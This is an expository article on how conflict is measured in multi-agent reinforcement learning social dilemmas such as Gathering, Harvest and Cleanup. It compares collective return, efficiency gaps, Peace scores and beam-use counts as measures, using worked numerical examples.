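# Measuring conflict in multi-agent reinforcement learning: collective return, equality, sustainability and attack counts

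## The games, the beam and two meanings of conflict

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies computer programs that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learning programs. Part of the field deals with social dilemmas, situations in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all would do better if everyone held back. Since 2017 researchers, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, have built such situations as small video games on a grid and let groups of programs learn to play them. They score the groups on total reward, how evenly the members share it, how long the resource lasts and how often members attack one another. These scores are often treated as measures of conflict. Whether they measure it depends on how conflict is defined, and at least two definitions are in use that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same game.

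### Learning by trial and error

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first of these games, Gathering, in which two players collect apples. Each player is an *agent*, a program that repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and sometimes gets a numerical reward. In Gathering, the agent observes a window of grid squares, most of them ahead of it. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam, and it gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. An *episode* lasts 1,000 time steps, after which the game restarts. An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards in an episode.

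The agent learns to play by trial and error, starting with random moves. A small neural network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. When the outcome is better or worse than estimated, the learning rule moves the estimate slightly towards it. The agent relies more on these estimates as training goes on, though the Gathering agents still chose about one move in ten at random to keep exploring. After 40 million steps, the agent has a fairly settled way of turning observations into actions, which researchers call a *policy*.

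Later rewards count for less. With Gathering's default discount of 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. Discounting affects aggression because firing at a rival brings a reward only later, if at all, through the apples that the absent rival leaves behind. Leibo and colleagues found that agents that discounted the future less used the beam more readily.

These simple agents get no reward for hitting each other. They do not negotiate, and each treats the others as part of the environment. Words like "aggressive" and "greedy" describe only what the agents do and the payoffs they face.

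Such a game is called a *Markov game*. At each time step it has a state, which in Gathering consists of the positions of the players and the apples and whether anyone is out of play. All players act at once, and the state and their joint choice determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward each player gets. Earlier events affect these outcomes only through the present state, which players usually observe only in part. One player's gain need not be another's loss. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course unit on game theory for AI, uses the term *mixed-motive* for settings where the agents' aims partly overlap and partly clash.

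### Social dilemmas, from single moves to policies

A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state that both players see in full, so its payoffs fit in a table. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
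| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Four letters name the payoffs. R, for reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate, here 3. P, for punishment, is what each gets when both defect, here 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation of 4, and leaves the cooperator with S, the sucker's payoff of 0. A matrix game is a social dilemma when these inequalities hold:

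- R > P: both players cooperating is better than both defecting.
- R > S: it is also better than being the one who cooperates alone.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The table meets every condition, including greed and fear. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome, so greed is the only motive to defect. In Stag Hunt, cooperating with a partner gives a higher payoff than exploiting one, so the only motive is fear.

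In a game of a thousand steps, though, no single move amounts to "defect". Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation belongs to whole policies and comes in degrees, so they applied the same inequalities to the payoffs of policies. Their definition starts with a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting. R, P, S and T are the average payoffs when policies from these sets play each other in every pairing. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if these payoffs satisfy the inequalities from at least one starting state.

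Much then depends on which policies go into each set. To sort them, one chooses a measure of social behaviour, such as a policy's level of aggressiveness α, and sets two cut-offs. A policy with α below the lower cut-off counts as cooperating, one with α above the upper cut-off counts as defecting, and anything in between belongs to neither set. For Gathering, the measure was the number of times an agent fired its beam divided by the time both agents were in play. Leibo and colleagues drew their cooperators from agents that had trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs and seldom fired, and their defectors from agents that had trained with scarce apples and long time-outs and fired often.

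Most of the settings that met the inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arises because an agent that removes its rival has all the apples to itself. Fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone in the field, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

So the definition of the game already includes a measure of conflict. In Gathering, "defector" means "heavy user of the beam", and a setting qualifies as a dilemma only if two heavy users earn less reward than two light ones. Because settings are selected this way, mutual aggression lowers the pair's reward in every qualifying setting, and this can't be reported as a discovery about them. Experiments are still needed to determine which settings qualify, and not all of them did.

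The measure in the definition does not have to be one of aggression. In Wolfpack, the companion game in the same work, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. The defectors are the wolves that hunt alone, and no wolf attacks another.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition of a social dilemma to any number of players. A payoff table becomes unwieldy with five players, so the paper used a *Schelling diagram*, which plots the payoffs to a cooperator and to a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. Universal cooperation must pay better than universal defection, and better than cooperating while everyone else defects. Fear means that defecting pays more when few others cooperate, and greed means that it pays more when many do. The condition 2R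 > T + S has no counterpart here. To draw the curves, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or free-ride instead of classifying agents by whether they fired the beam at others. In one game they made cooperators by blocking some agents from picking apples where apples were sparse, and in the other they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean.

### Apples, rivers and a beam

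In Gathering, an apple grows back a fixed time after someone takes it, so overharvesting cannot permanently deplete the supply. Players can compete only by reaching an apple first or by using the beam to temporarily remove the other from play.

The commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) removes that safety. Later work calls it Harvest or Commons Harvest. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the players have picked bare stays bare until the next episode. In the version that Hughes and colleagues built, an empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if three or more apples are nearby, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and no chance if there are none. Each harvester keeps the whole apple but bears only a share of the damage to the stock. Perolat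 and colleagues trained a single agent by itself on a small map, and it learned to spare the stock. The same restraint is risky when other agents are present, because a neighbour may take the last apple.

Cleanup requires effort from its players, while Harvest requires restraint. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a body of water some distance away is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the water, and each episode starts with too much for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the player away from the apples, so each player does better by leaving it to the others. If they all do this, nobody gets any apples. In Hughes and colleagues' versions of both games, the beam fines its target instead of removing it, and the user loses a small amount of reward.

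*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) collects these games and many others into a test suite with more than 50 *substrates* (game worlds without their players) and over 250 test scenarios. Each scenario mixes the agents under test, the *focal population*, with a *background population* of agents they have not encountered before. The main score is the average return of the focal agents alone. For example, one Clean Up scenario places four focal players with three background players that eat but never clean. Returns from two games of the same name are not always comparable, because the versions differ. In Melting Pot, Clean Up has seven players rather than the five used by Hughes and colleagues, and apples in Commons Harvest regrow at half the speed or less.

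### Conflict as avoidable welfare loss

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that is off the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that some other outcome would have been better for at least one agent and worse for none. War and lawsuits are conflict in this sense, and so is the exhaustion of a shared natural resource, even if no agent attacks another. When agents have the same goal and still fail to reach it, Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination instead. They acknowledge in a footnote that other writers often use "conflict" more narrowly.

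In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is off the frontier, since both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The two lopsided outcomes are on it because any change would leave the player with 4 worse off. One-sided exploitation gives the pair a total of 4 instead of the 6 they could have had, but it is not conflict in this sense, so a low total does not prove conflict.

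Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which is about future AI systems with general abilities, uses nearly the same idea. It defines "costly conflict" as a situation in which all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one they got. This definition is appealing because it captures what is puzzling about fighting, which is why capable agents would end up with an outcome they would all gladly give up for another. Clifton's main explanations are that the parties have private information they have reason to hide, cannot make binding promises, or fail to settle on the same peaceful arrangement.

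Whether a conflict involves avoidable loss depends on whose preferences count. Clifton notes that if an agent wants its rival to suffer as an end in itself, there may be no outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. In that case, even a ruinous war involves no avoidable loss by the fighters' own standards. Onlookers may disagree. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the introduction to the same series, separates conflict that is bad for the fighters from conflict that is bad "by our lights". The question also arises for apple-picking agents. Hughes and colleagues gave some of theirs an added distaste for earning less than others, and such an agent may be content with an outcome that looks poor when measured in apples.

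Conflict in this sense can be called *avoidable welfare loss*, the amount by which an outcome is worse for the agents than another they could have reached.

### Conflict as costly harm

Economists who study war and litigation define conflict by what the parties do. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define it as interactions in which two or more parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, whereas the inputs to ordinary production work together. Armies, lawyers and lobbyists are all inputs of this kind. In the simplest model they use, side a's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, g_a / (g_a + g_b). If both sides start with equal effort and one doubles its own, its chance rises from one half to two thirds and the other's falls to one third.

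Applied to single acts, the economists' definition becomes *costly harm*, meaning an act that lowers another agent's payoff at some cost to the agent who does it. The match is not exact, because the economists' definition involves at least two parties who each put something in. A lone attack on a passive victim would arguably fall outside that definition, but it counts as costly harm.

Tagging fits this meaning of conflict well. Perolat and colleagues point out that a hit doesn't directly reward or penalize either agent, but the tagged agent misses apples during its time-out, and the tagger has spent time chasing and aiming that it could have spent collecting apples. They call an outbreak of tagging "conflict" without further argument. Leibo and colleagues treat beam use in Gathering in much the same way.

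An agent can also harm others while increasing its own reward. In Coins, a two-player Melting Pot game, a player earns 1 for any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. An agent that takes every coin it can reach therefore benefits from harming its partner. Some background players, once provoked, temporarily pursue their partner's coins in preference to their own, and Agapiou and colleagues describe them as hurting themselves to hurt the partner. Overharvesting in the commons game benefits the agent that does it, since each apple taken from a thin patch rewards the taker and hurts the others.

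Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2011), in *Economic Perspectives on Peace and Conflict*, gave an earlier, stricter version of the economists' definition, which also required that the struggle bring no benefit to third parties. This excludes sport, which spectators enjoy, and competition for promotion, which usually helps the firm. Skaperdas and Vaidya keep the condition only for what they call pure conflict. The difference can matter in a game with many players. If a shot drives a greedy harvester off a sparse patch, bystanders may gain, and the exchange of fire would then be conflict under the later definition but not under the earlier one.

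### One patch, two players

A small example shows that avoidable welfare loss and costly harm can each occur without the other. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A and B, share an apple patch. If both pick with restraint, the patch yields 6 apples and each gets 3. If one grabs and the other holds back, the patch yields only 4, and the grabber gets them all. If both grab, the patch collapses and each gets 1. Now suppose A also has a beam. Firing it takes A as long as picking one apple and puts B out of play, whatever B had planned. A then picks alone and with restraint, and ends with 6 − 1 = 5 apples while B gets 0.

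If both players grab, each gets one apple when each could have had three, so there is a large avoidable loss. Grabbing hurts the other player, but neither player gives up anything to cause that harm, because grabbing always gets a player one more apple than restraint would, whatever the other does.

Suppose instead that A fires. A gives up an apple to deprive B of everything, which is costly harm. But A gets 5 apples, and any other outcome of this game would leave A with fewer. The outcome is therefore on the Pareto frontier, and there is no avoidable loss. An observer who counted shots would record peace in the first case and an attack in the second, even though the pair's total was 2 apples without the shot and 5 with it.

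In this example, "cost" means what A gives up to fire the shot, before counting any gains from it. If it meant a net loss to A, both players would have been better off had A not fired, and costly harm between two players would always involve avoidable loss. The economists' usage favours the first meaning, since an army costs money even to the side that wins.

It also depends on what the players were able to do. If B could have agreed to stay away in return for half an apple, A would have had 5.5 and B 0.5, which both prefer to 5 and 0, so the shot would have been wasteful after all. In the grid worlds, an alternative like this is nearly always possible in principle, because a player can walk away. A tag there will usually waste at least the steps the tagger used to aim. Those steps may be worth an apple or two, while the target loses the apples it could have picked during its time-out. Any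 further loss or gain to the group depends on what happens to the apples in the meantime.

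## Conflict as lost group welfare: collective return

If conflict means avoidable welfare loss, total reward is the obvious measure, because a group that wastes its opportunities finishes the episode with less. In a game where agents earn reward by collecting apples, this means counting the apples the group has collected by the end.

Collective return has several advantages over a count of attacks. It falls whether agents shoot each other, strip a patch of apples or leave the river dirty. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which acts are hostile, which is hard because taking the last apple in a patch can do more damage than firing a beam. It also puts any two policies for the same game on one scale, even if only one of them uses the beam.

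Collective return may also reflect the harm done by attacks. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which tests game-playing policies written by large language models, states that aggression in Gathering "wastes time and reduces total welfare". If so, collective return already includes the harm done by the beam, and a separate penalty for each shot would count it twice.

### The formula and its units

Perolat and colleagues call the total the utilitarian metric, or efficiency, and define it as

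U = E[(R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / T]

Here R_i is the return of agent i, N is the number of agents, T is the episode length in time steps, and E is the average over episodes. If twelve agents each collect 50 apples in 1,000 steps, the sum is 600 and U is 0.6 apples per step.

Perolat and colleagues describe U as an average over players, which in this example would be 50, but their formula divides by time, not by the number of players. This makes no difference when comparing two policies in the same game, since N and T are fixed, but it matters when the group changes size. If 24 agents share the same 600 apples, U is still 0.6, but the average player gets 25 apples instead of 50. Someone who took U for a per-player average would wrongly conclude that players were no worse off on average in the larger group.

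U also counts an apple the same whenever an agent eats it, while the agents learn to maximise a discounted sum. Suppose an agent can take either 20 apples in the first 20 steps and none afterwards, or 60 apples spread evenly over 1,000 steps. With the usual discount of 0.99 per step, the quick harvest is worth about 18 apples at the start of the episode and the slow one about 6. A group whose members all harvest quickly can therefore have a low U even though each member does well on the discounted return it was trained to maximise. Whether that is a welfare loss again depends on whose preferences count.

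### Choosing something to compare with

A total of 600 apples is not yet a loss. It becomes one only by comparison with what the same agents could have collected.

In a small game, one can calculate the best possible total by checking every combination of fixed actions. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) defines a game's maximum social welfare as the highest sum of expected payoffs that any combination of strategies produces. Strategies that involve chance don't need checking, because their total is a weighted average of the totals of fixed choices and so can't exceed the best of them. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) uses a game with seven agents and three actions each, which makes 2,187 combinations.

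Exactly one of those combinations gives the highest total, and it is not an equilibrium, because at least one agent would gain by switching actions on its own. The game has three equilibria in fixed actions, each with a different total. Lost welfare could therefore plausibly be measured against either the best outcome or the best equilibrium, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is a large loss relative to mutual cooperation but no loss relative to the best equilibrium, since it is the only equilibrium.

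Hammond and colleagues and Clifton define conflict by comparing an outcome with any other the agents could have had, stable or not, so the optimum fits their definitions better as a yardstick than the best equilibrium does. The best equilibrium is still useful for diagnosis. If the agents fall short of it, they have settled on a worse arrangement than their incentives allow. The remaining distance to the optimum comes from those incentives and will persist however well the agents learn.

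Economists call the ratio of an equilibrium's cost to the optimum's cost the price of anarchy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates it with a network of two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Each driver does at least as well on the second road, so all of them take it and the average trip lasts an hour. Splitting the traffic evenly would bring the average down to 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Better learning wouldn't shorten the average trip, because each driver is already making the best choice given what the others do.

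The same work points out that giving selfish learners an extra action can make their equilibrium worse. Adding a beam to a game, for example, can't lower the best total return the agents could reach, since they can leave it unused, but it can lower the total they end up with.

Researchers can't check every combination of policies in a grid world where each agent makes a thousand moves, so they have to use a substitute for the optimum. Perolat and colleagues took two kinds of policy, one that tags and one that doesn't, and measured the average return for every mix of the two. The best mix had seven players who did not tag, whereas in equilibrium everybody tagged. The best mix serves as a reference point only for groups made up of those two kinds of policy.

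Another substitute for the maximum return is the return of a group trained on shared reward, in which each agent learns from the total instead of from its own apples. Such agents have no selfish reason to fight or overharvest, so their return might be the highest the group can reach. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of games mostly taken from Melting Pot, by varying how much each agent's training reward depended on what the others received. With a weight of 0, an agent trains only on its own reward, and with a weight of 1, it counts everyone's reward equally. These are the mean returns for two of the nine games.

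| Weight on others' reward | Commons Harvest: Open | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 1,310 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 420 | 970 |

In Commons Harvest, agents collected more apples as reward sharing increased, up to full sharing. In Clean Up, agents with fully shared reward achieved little more than half as much as agents with a weight of 0.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this to two known problems with shared reward. An agent rewarded for everything the group does has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and it is rewarded even when it does nothing. Agapiou and colleagues had already seen signs of this in Melting Pot, where agents trained on shared reward did worse on average than selfish ones. Clean Up was an exception in that study because only the shared-reward agents learned to do significantly better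 than random play.

The return from shared-reward training is therefore only what one group achieved, and the best possible return may be much higher. The same is true of the third substitute, the best result anyone has found. Guo and colleagues use it to determine how much reward sharing each game needs, choosing the smallest weight whose return is at least 95% of the best. For Commons Harvest: Open they choose fully shared reward, because a weight of 0.75 yields 393 apples, which is only 94% of the best return of 420. With a 90% threshold, they would have chosen 0.75.

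Any total that a group has achieved is a lower bound on the optimum, so a loss measured from it is more likely to be too small than too large. But noise can inflate the measured loss, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. The Clean Up figure of 1,780, for example, has a standard deviation of 340.

### The efficiency gap

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, turned the comparison into a formula. Their benchmark has language models and human volunteers play 24 mixed-motive games, mostly simple ones with known payoffs. For each game they take the group's total payoff per round, W, the best attainable total, W*, and the total of some reference baseline, W_ref. The efficiency gap is

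(W* − W) / (W* − W_ref)

A group at the optimum has a gap of 0, and a group that does no better than the baseline has a gap of 1.

Comparing two games shows why a baseline is needed. In Xie and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection therefore yields 2 out of a possible 6, or 33%. In their public goods game, each of five players starts a round with 10 units and can put any number of them into a pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The total is 80 if everyone contributes everything and 50, or 63% of the maximum, if nobody contributes. Cooperation has failed completely in both games, but the plain ratio W/W* makes the second failure look much milder because the players keep the units they started with. If the gap is measured against a baseline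 of complete defection, it is 1 in both games. Xie and colleagues nonetheless use the plain ratio to score the public goods game.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the baseline could be mutual defection, which gives a total of 2, or random play, which gives an average total of 4.5.

| What the pair does | W | W/W* | Gap from a baseline of 2 | Gap from a baseline of 4.5 |
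|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One exploits the other | 5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

One-sided exploitation counts as a small failure under the first baseline and a serious one under the second. The choice of baseline doesn't change the order of the three rows, because within one game the gap is only a rescaled total. But it can change an average over several games, or whether a group has closed "most of the gap". Xie and colleagues also limit their normalised scores to the range 0 to 1, so a group that does worse than the baseline gets the same score as one that matches it.

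The choice of W* matters even more when nobody knows the optimum. For example, the Clean Up agents with a weight of 0.75 got 1,310, and the selfish agents' 0 can serve as the baseline. If W* is the best known result, 1,780, the gap is 0.26, so the group lost about a quarter of what it could have had. If W* is the shared-reward agents' 970, the same 1,310 gives a gap of −0.35, which would mean the group's loss was negative.

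### When a lower total is not a conflict

Xie and colleagues call their measure the "Pareto efficiency gap", but W is a sum, and a low sum need not mean conflict in the sense used by Hammond and colleagues. One-sided exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one example. For another, suppose two agents can end an episode with returns of (10, 10) or (15, 2). The second outcome has a lower total, 17 rather than 20, but the first agent prefers it, so both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier.

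A third possible outcome is (9, 9). Both agents would prefer (10, 10), so this one is a conflict. Its total of 18 is higher than the 17 of (15, 2), so collective return ranks it above (15, 2), even though (15, 2) is not a conflict.

The outcome with the highest total return is always on the Pareto frontier, because any change that helped one agent and hurt none would raise the total further. A group that reaches this outcome has no avoidable loss. A group with a lower total may have wasted something, or may only have divided things in a way that helps some members less than it hurts others. We can't tell which from the total alone.

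They always agree if agents can transfer reward to one another without loss. The outcome (15, 2) is then no longer on the frontier, because the agents could play for (10, 10) and the second could transfer 6 to the first, leaving both better off with 16 and 4. In general, any outcome below the maximum total is worse for everyone than some division of that maximum. Most grid worlds don't allow such transfers, because an agent can't pass on an apple it has eaten.

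Taking turns can have a similar effect. If the two agents swap places every episode, (15, 2) and (2, 15) average to 8.5 each, and both would prefer 10. When agents are equally likely to be in any position, a higher total means a higher expected return for each. This is perhaps the best defence of the sum in symmetric games, but it fails if the same agent gets the 15 every time.

Training on partly shared reward also moves the frontier. With a weight of 0.5 on the other's reward, an agent in a two-player game effectively keeps two thirds of its own reward and receives one third of its partner's. The outcome (15, 2) is then worth about 10.7 to the first agent, who still prefers it to (10, 10). With a weight of 0.75, it is worth only 9.4 to the first agent and 7.6 to the second, so both prefer (10, 10). Choosing (15, 2) is now an avoidable loss rather than a matter of distribution, although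 the apples collected in each outcome have not changed. At a weight of 1, all agents have the same goal and the total identifies the frontier exactly, but failures among such agents count as miscoordination, not conflict.

Adding up returns also assumes that one agent's unit of reward is worth as much as another's. Doubling the first agent's rewards would not change its best policy or which outcomes are on the frontier. But it would turn the two outcomes into (20, 10) and (30, 2), and the lopsided one would now have the higher total, 32 against 30. Equal weights seem natural when every agent gets 1 per apple, but the designer still chooses them. The designer also chooses the fines in some versions of the beam, which lower the sum with every hit.

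### Games with a fixed total

In a zero-sum game, the players' returns always add up to zero. Melting Pot includes some zero-sum games, such as Running With Scissors, a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors. Agapiou and colleagues cite these games as a reason not to use collective return across the whole suite, and instead score the average return of the agents under test. The efficiency gap can't measure conflict in these games either, because W, W* and W_ref are all zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

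Collective return can't show conflict in settings where no agent can gain without another losing, but this is a defect only for some meanings of conflict. Every outcome in these settings is on the Pareto frontier, so there is no avoidable loss. Hammond and colleagues leave them out of their classification of cooperation failures for this reason. Two players who spend a whole match shooting at each other are in conflict only in the sense of costly harm, which collective return can't show.

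Games with a nearly fixed total have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a field grows 200 apples per episode, two peaceful agents pick 100 each, and one agent alone can pick 190. If one agent keeps its rival out of play for the whole episode, the total falls by 5% and the rival's harvest falls to zero. Gathering can come close to this when apples are scarce, since overharvesting can't damage the supply and one agent may be able to pick almost everything that grows. In such a field, collective return depends much more on how much time the agents waste than on which of them gets shot.

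### Collective return as the headline number

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still tend to judge success mainly by collective return, U, often alongside other scores. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) bases its claim of the best collective performance in Cleanup on U. It also reports how much the agents contribute by cleaning, C, and the group's reward per unit of cleaning, U/C. Together, C and U/C distinguish a group that cleans too little from one that cleans a lot to little effect. The paper's method ranked first on both measures. Reporting them is an easy way to find out why a collective return is low, but it works only in games where the harvest depends mainly on one kind of work.

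Guo and colleagues plot their training results as return curves, but they also count a separate behaviour in each game because return alone does not fully capture what agents do. In Commons Harvest, they count the apples left on the map. Agents trained to be altruistic sometimes showed too much restraint and left apples for others, so the group harvested less.

A high total can also have little to do with how self-interested agents treat each other. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) maximises efficiency, a measure it takes from Perolat and colleagues, along with the return of the worst-off agent. Its agents follow programs selected for how well the whole group does. The paper acknowledges that the resulting cooperation comes from optimising the group jointly and is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. Its totals are good candidates for W* because they show how much a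 well-designed group can harvest, but they are not evidence that agents with competing interests have stopped fighting.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) puts language models into new versions of Cleanup and Harvest and plots the mean return per agent against inequality. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return in both games and one of the most even distributions. The paper also concludes that no model fully resolves either dilemma. Returns alone are enough to rank the models, since they all played the same games. Judging whether a dilemma is resolved also requires a standard for resolution, and a different standard could change the conclusion even if the models played the same way.

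## Conflict as harm to others: beam use, tags and Peace

Two groups can collect the same number of apples, and so have the same collective return, while their members treat each other very differently. Twelve agents may pick side by side in one group, while in the other a few agents keep knocking the rest out of play and take the apples their victims would have had. Counting attacks distinguishes the two groups.

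Counting attacks also avoids the need to know the best possible total or choose a baseline. It works even in games with a fixed total, where there is no avoidable loss to measure. A log of who attacked whom and when makes it possible to distinguish a feud between two agents from one agent attacking eleven others. And if conflict means harm to others, an attack is conflict even when the group's harvest doesn't fall.

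It is less obvious what to count.

### From a shot to a lost apple

Studies of these games report "aggression", "zaps", "tagging" or "conflict", and they may mean any of four quantities:

- beam use, which is how often agents fire, whether or not they hit anyone
- hits, or tags if only the hits that take effect count
- the number of steps that victims spend in time-out
- the reward that victims lose.

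Suppose the agents in the commons game fire 100 times in an episode and hit 40 times. Each hit puts its target out of play for 25 steps, for a total of 1,000 steps of time-out. If the targets had each been picking one apple every 20 steps, they lose about 50 apples in total, but they lose nothing if they were standing on a bare patch with no other apples in reach.

A recording of an episode shows the shots, hits and time-outs, but not how many more apples an agent would have collected if it had not been tagged. This is probably why studies report shots or time-outs instead of lost apples.

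Beam use is a closer measure of what attackers give up to harm others than of the harm itself, which is the reward their victims lose. Tags and time-outs approximate that harm reasonably well as long as a step in play is worth about the same to every victim.

### Beam-use rate and Peace

For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues measured shots per step, counting only steps when both agents were in play. An agent has nobody to shoot at while its rival is away, so including those steps could make it look less aggressive merely because it had already removed its rival.

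Perolat and colleagues measured time-outs instead. Their Peace score is

P = E[N × T − Σ_i Σ_t I(i, t)] / T

where N, T and E mean the same as in the formula for U, and I(i, t) is 1 if agent i is in time-out at step t and 0 otherwise. P is the average number of agents in play, so its highest value is N.

If every time-out ends before the episode does, Peace (P) equals N − (number of tags × time-out length) / T. With twelve agents, a 1,000-step episode and time-outs of 25 steps, each tag lowers P by 0.025, and 48 tags lower it from 12 to 10.8. Peace therefore depends on how many tags land and how long each time-out lasts, but not on beams that miss.

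The two measures can give very different results. Here are three invented 1,000-step episodes of a two-player game in which, as in Gathering, a tag takes two hits. Only one player fires.

| Episode | Shots | Tags | Time-out length | Beam-use rate | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild shooter | 200 | 0 | 50 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Sharpshooter | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0.04 | 1.50 |
| Sharpshooter, short time-outs | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.02 | 1.95 |

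Measured by beam-use rate, the wild shooter is five times as aggressive as the sharpshooter with the same time-outs. Peace is closer to the harm here, because it counts the wild shooter's episode as perfectly peaceful and reflects that the sharpshooter's target misses half the game.

The two sharpshooters fire the same shots and make the same tags. Their scores differ only because the designer chose different time-outs. This is reasonable for Peace, since a longer time-out does more harm, but harder to defend for the beam-use rate, which is supposed to describe how the agent behaves.

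Gathering agents keep choosing one move in ten at random from eight actions, so each fires by accident about once every 80 steps. An agent that never chose to attack would still fire about 12 times in an episode, a beam-use rate of roughly 0.0125. At the start of training, when every action is random, this rate is ten times as high.

Taken literally, the measure also counts shots fired while the rival is out, but leaves those steps out of the denominator. An agent that keeps its rival out for 800 of 1,000 steps fires about 10 random shots in that time. Those shots add 0.05 to its rate because the denominator includes only the other 200 steps.

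Accidental hits also lower Peace. Perolat and colleagues saw Peace rise early in training because the agents, which began by acting at random, found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped. The low score at the start therefore came from random hits by agents that had not yet learned to attack.

### What made the Gathering agents shoot

Leibo and colleagues tested whether scarcity leads to conflict by measuring the beam-use rate, or how often agents fired their beams. They varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when time-outs were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and if the rate changed with further training, it nearly always rose.

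Conflict was more common when time-outs were longer. The paper calls the time-out length the "conflict-cost", but a time-out mostly harms the target, and a longer one gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. Suppose a scarce field grows one apple every ten steps, and two agents share the apples equally. Removing the rival for 20 steps brings the attacker one extra apple, and removing it for 200 steps brings ten, though the attacker has to aim and hit twice in both cases.

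In a very rich field, apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, so an agent gains nothing by removing its rival. Even the agents that discounted the future least did not learn to attack in such a field.

This is good evidence that agents attack more when they gain more from it. It is weaker evidence of how much harm they do, because the harm per tag also changes with the settings. If time-outs are ten times as long and agents make twice as many tags, victims spend about twenty times as long out of play. When apples are scarce, agents fire more, but victims lose fewer apples per step in time-out because there are fewer to pick. The beam-use rate could therefore rise while the number of apples lost to attacks fell.

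The rate also depends on skill. In another experiment by Leibo and colleagues, agents with larger neural networks used the beam more. Their explanation is that hitting a moving rival is hard to learn, while picking apples hardly depends on what the rival does. In Wolfpack, where hunting together is the harder skill, larger networks instead made agents more cooperative.

Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience, by contrast, attacked less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. So a low beam-use rate may mean that attacking isn't worthwhile, that the agents aim badly, or that their targets have become hard to hit. Only the first would normally count as a more peaceful relationship.

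### What the beam does in each game

The effect of a "beam" hit differs greatly between implementations. At the mild end, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma et al., 2026) uses versions of Cleanup and Harvest in which a hit only moves the target to a random starting location.

In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the Melting Pot games in the table, sixteen players eat berries and can replant them in one of three colours. The more common a colour is, the faster its berries ripen. In Territory, another of these games, players earn reward from walls they have painted in their own colour.

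| Game | Effect of the beam |
|---|---|
| Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | Two hits remove the target for a period that the experimenter sets |
| Commons game (Perolat and colleagues) | One hit removes the target for 25 steps |
| Harvest and Cleanup, 2018 (Hughes and colleagues) | One hit costs the target 50 reward and the user 1; a miss costs nothing |
| Clean Up in Melting Pot (Agapiou and colleagues) | One hit removes the target for 50 steps |
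| Allelopathic Harvest (Agapiou and colleagues) | One hit freezes the target for 25 steps; a second within 50 steps removes it for 25 steps and costs it 10 reward |
| Territory (Agapiou and colleagues) | Two hits remove the target for good, and its walls become unclaimed |
| CleanUp and Harvest, 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | One hit moves the target to a random starting location |

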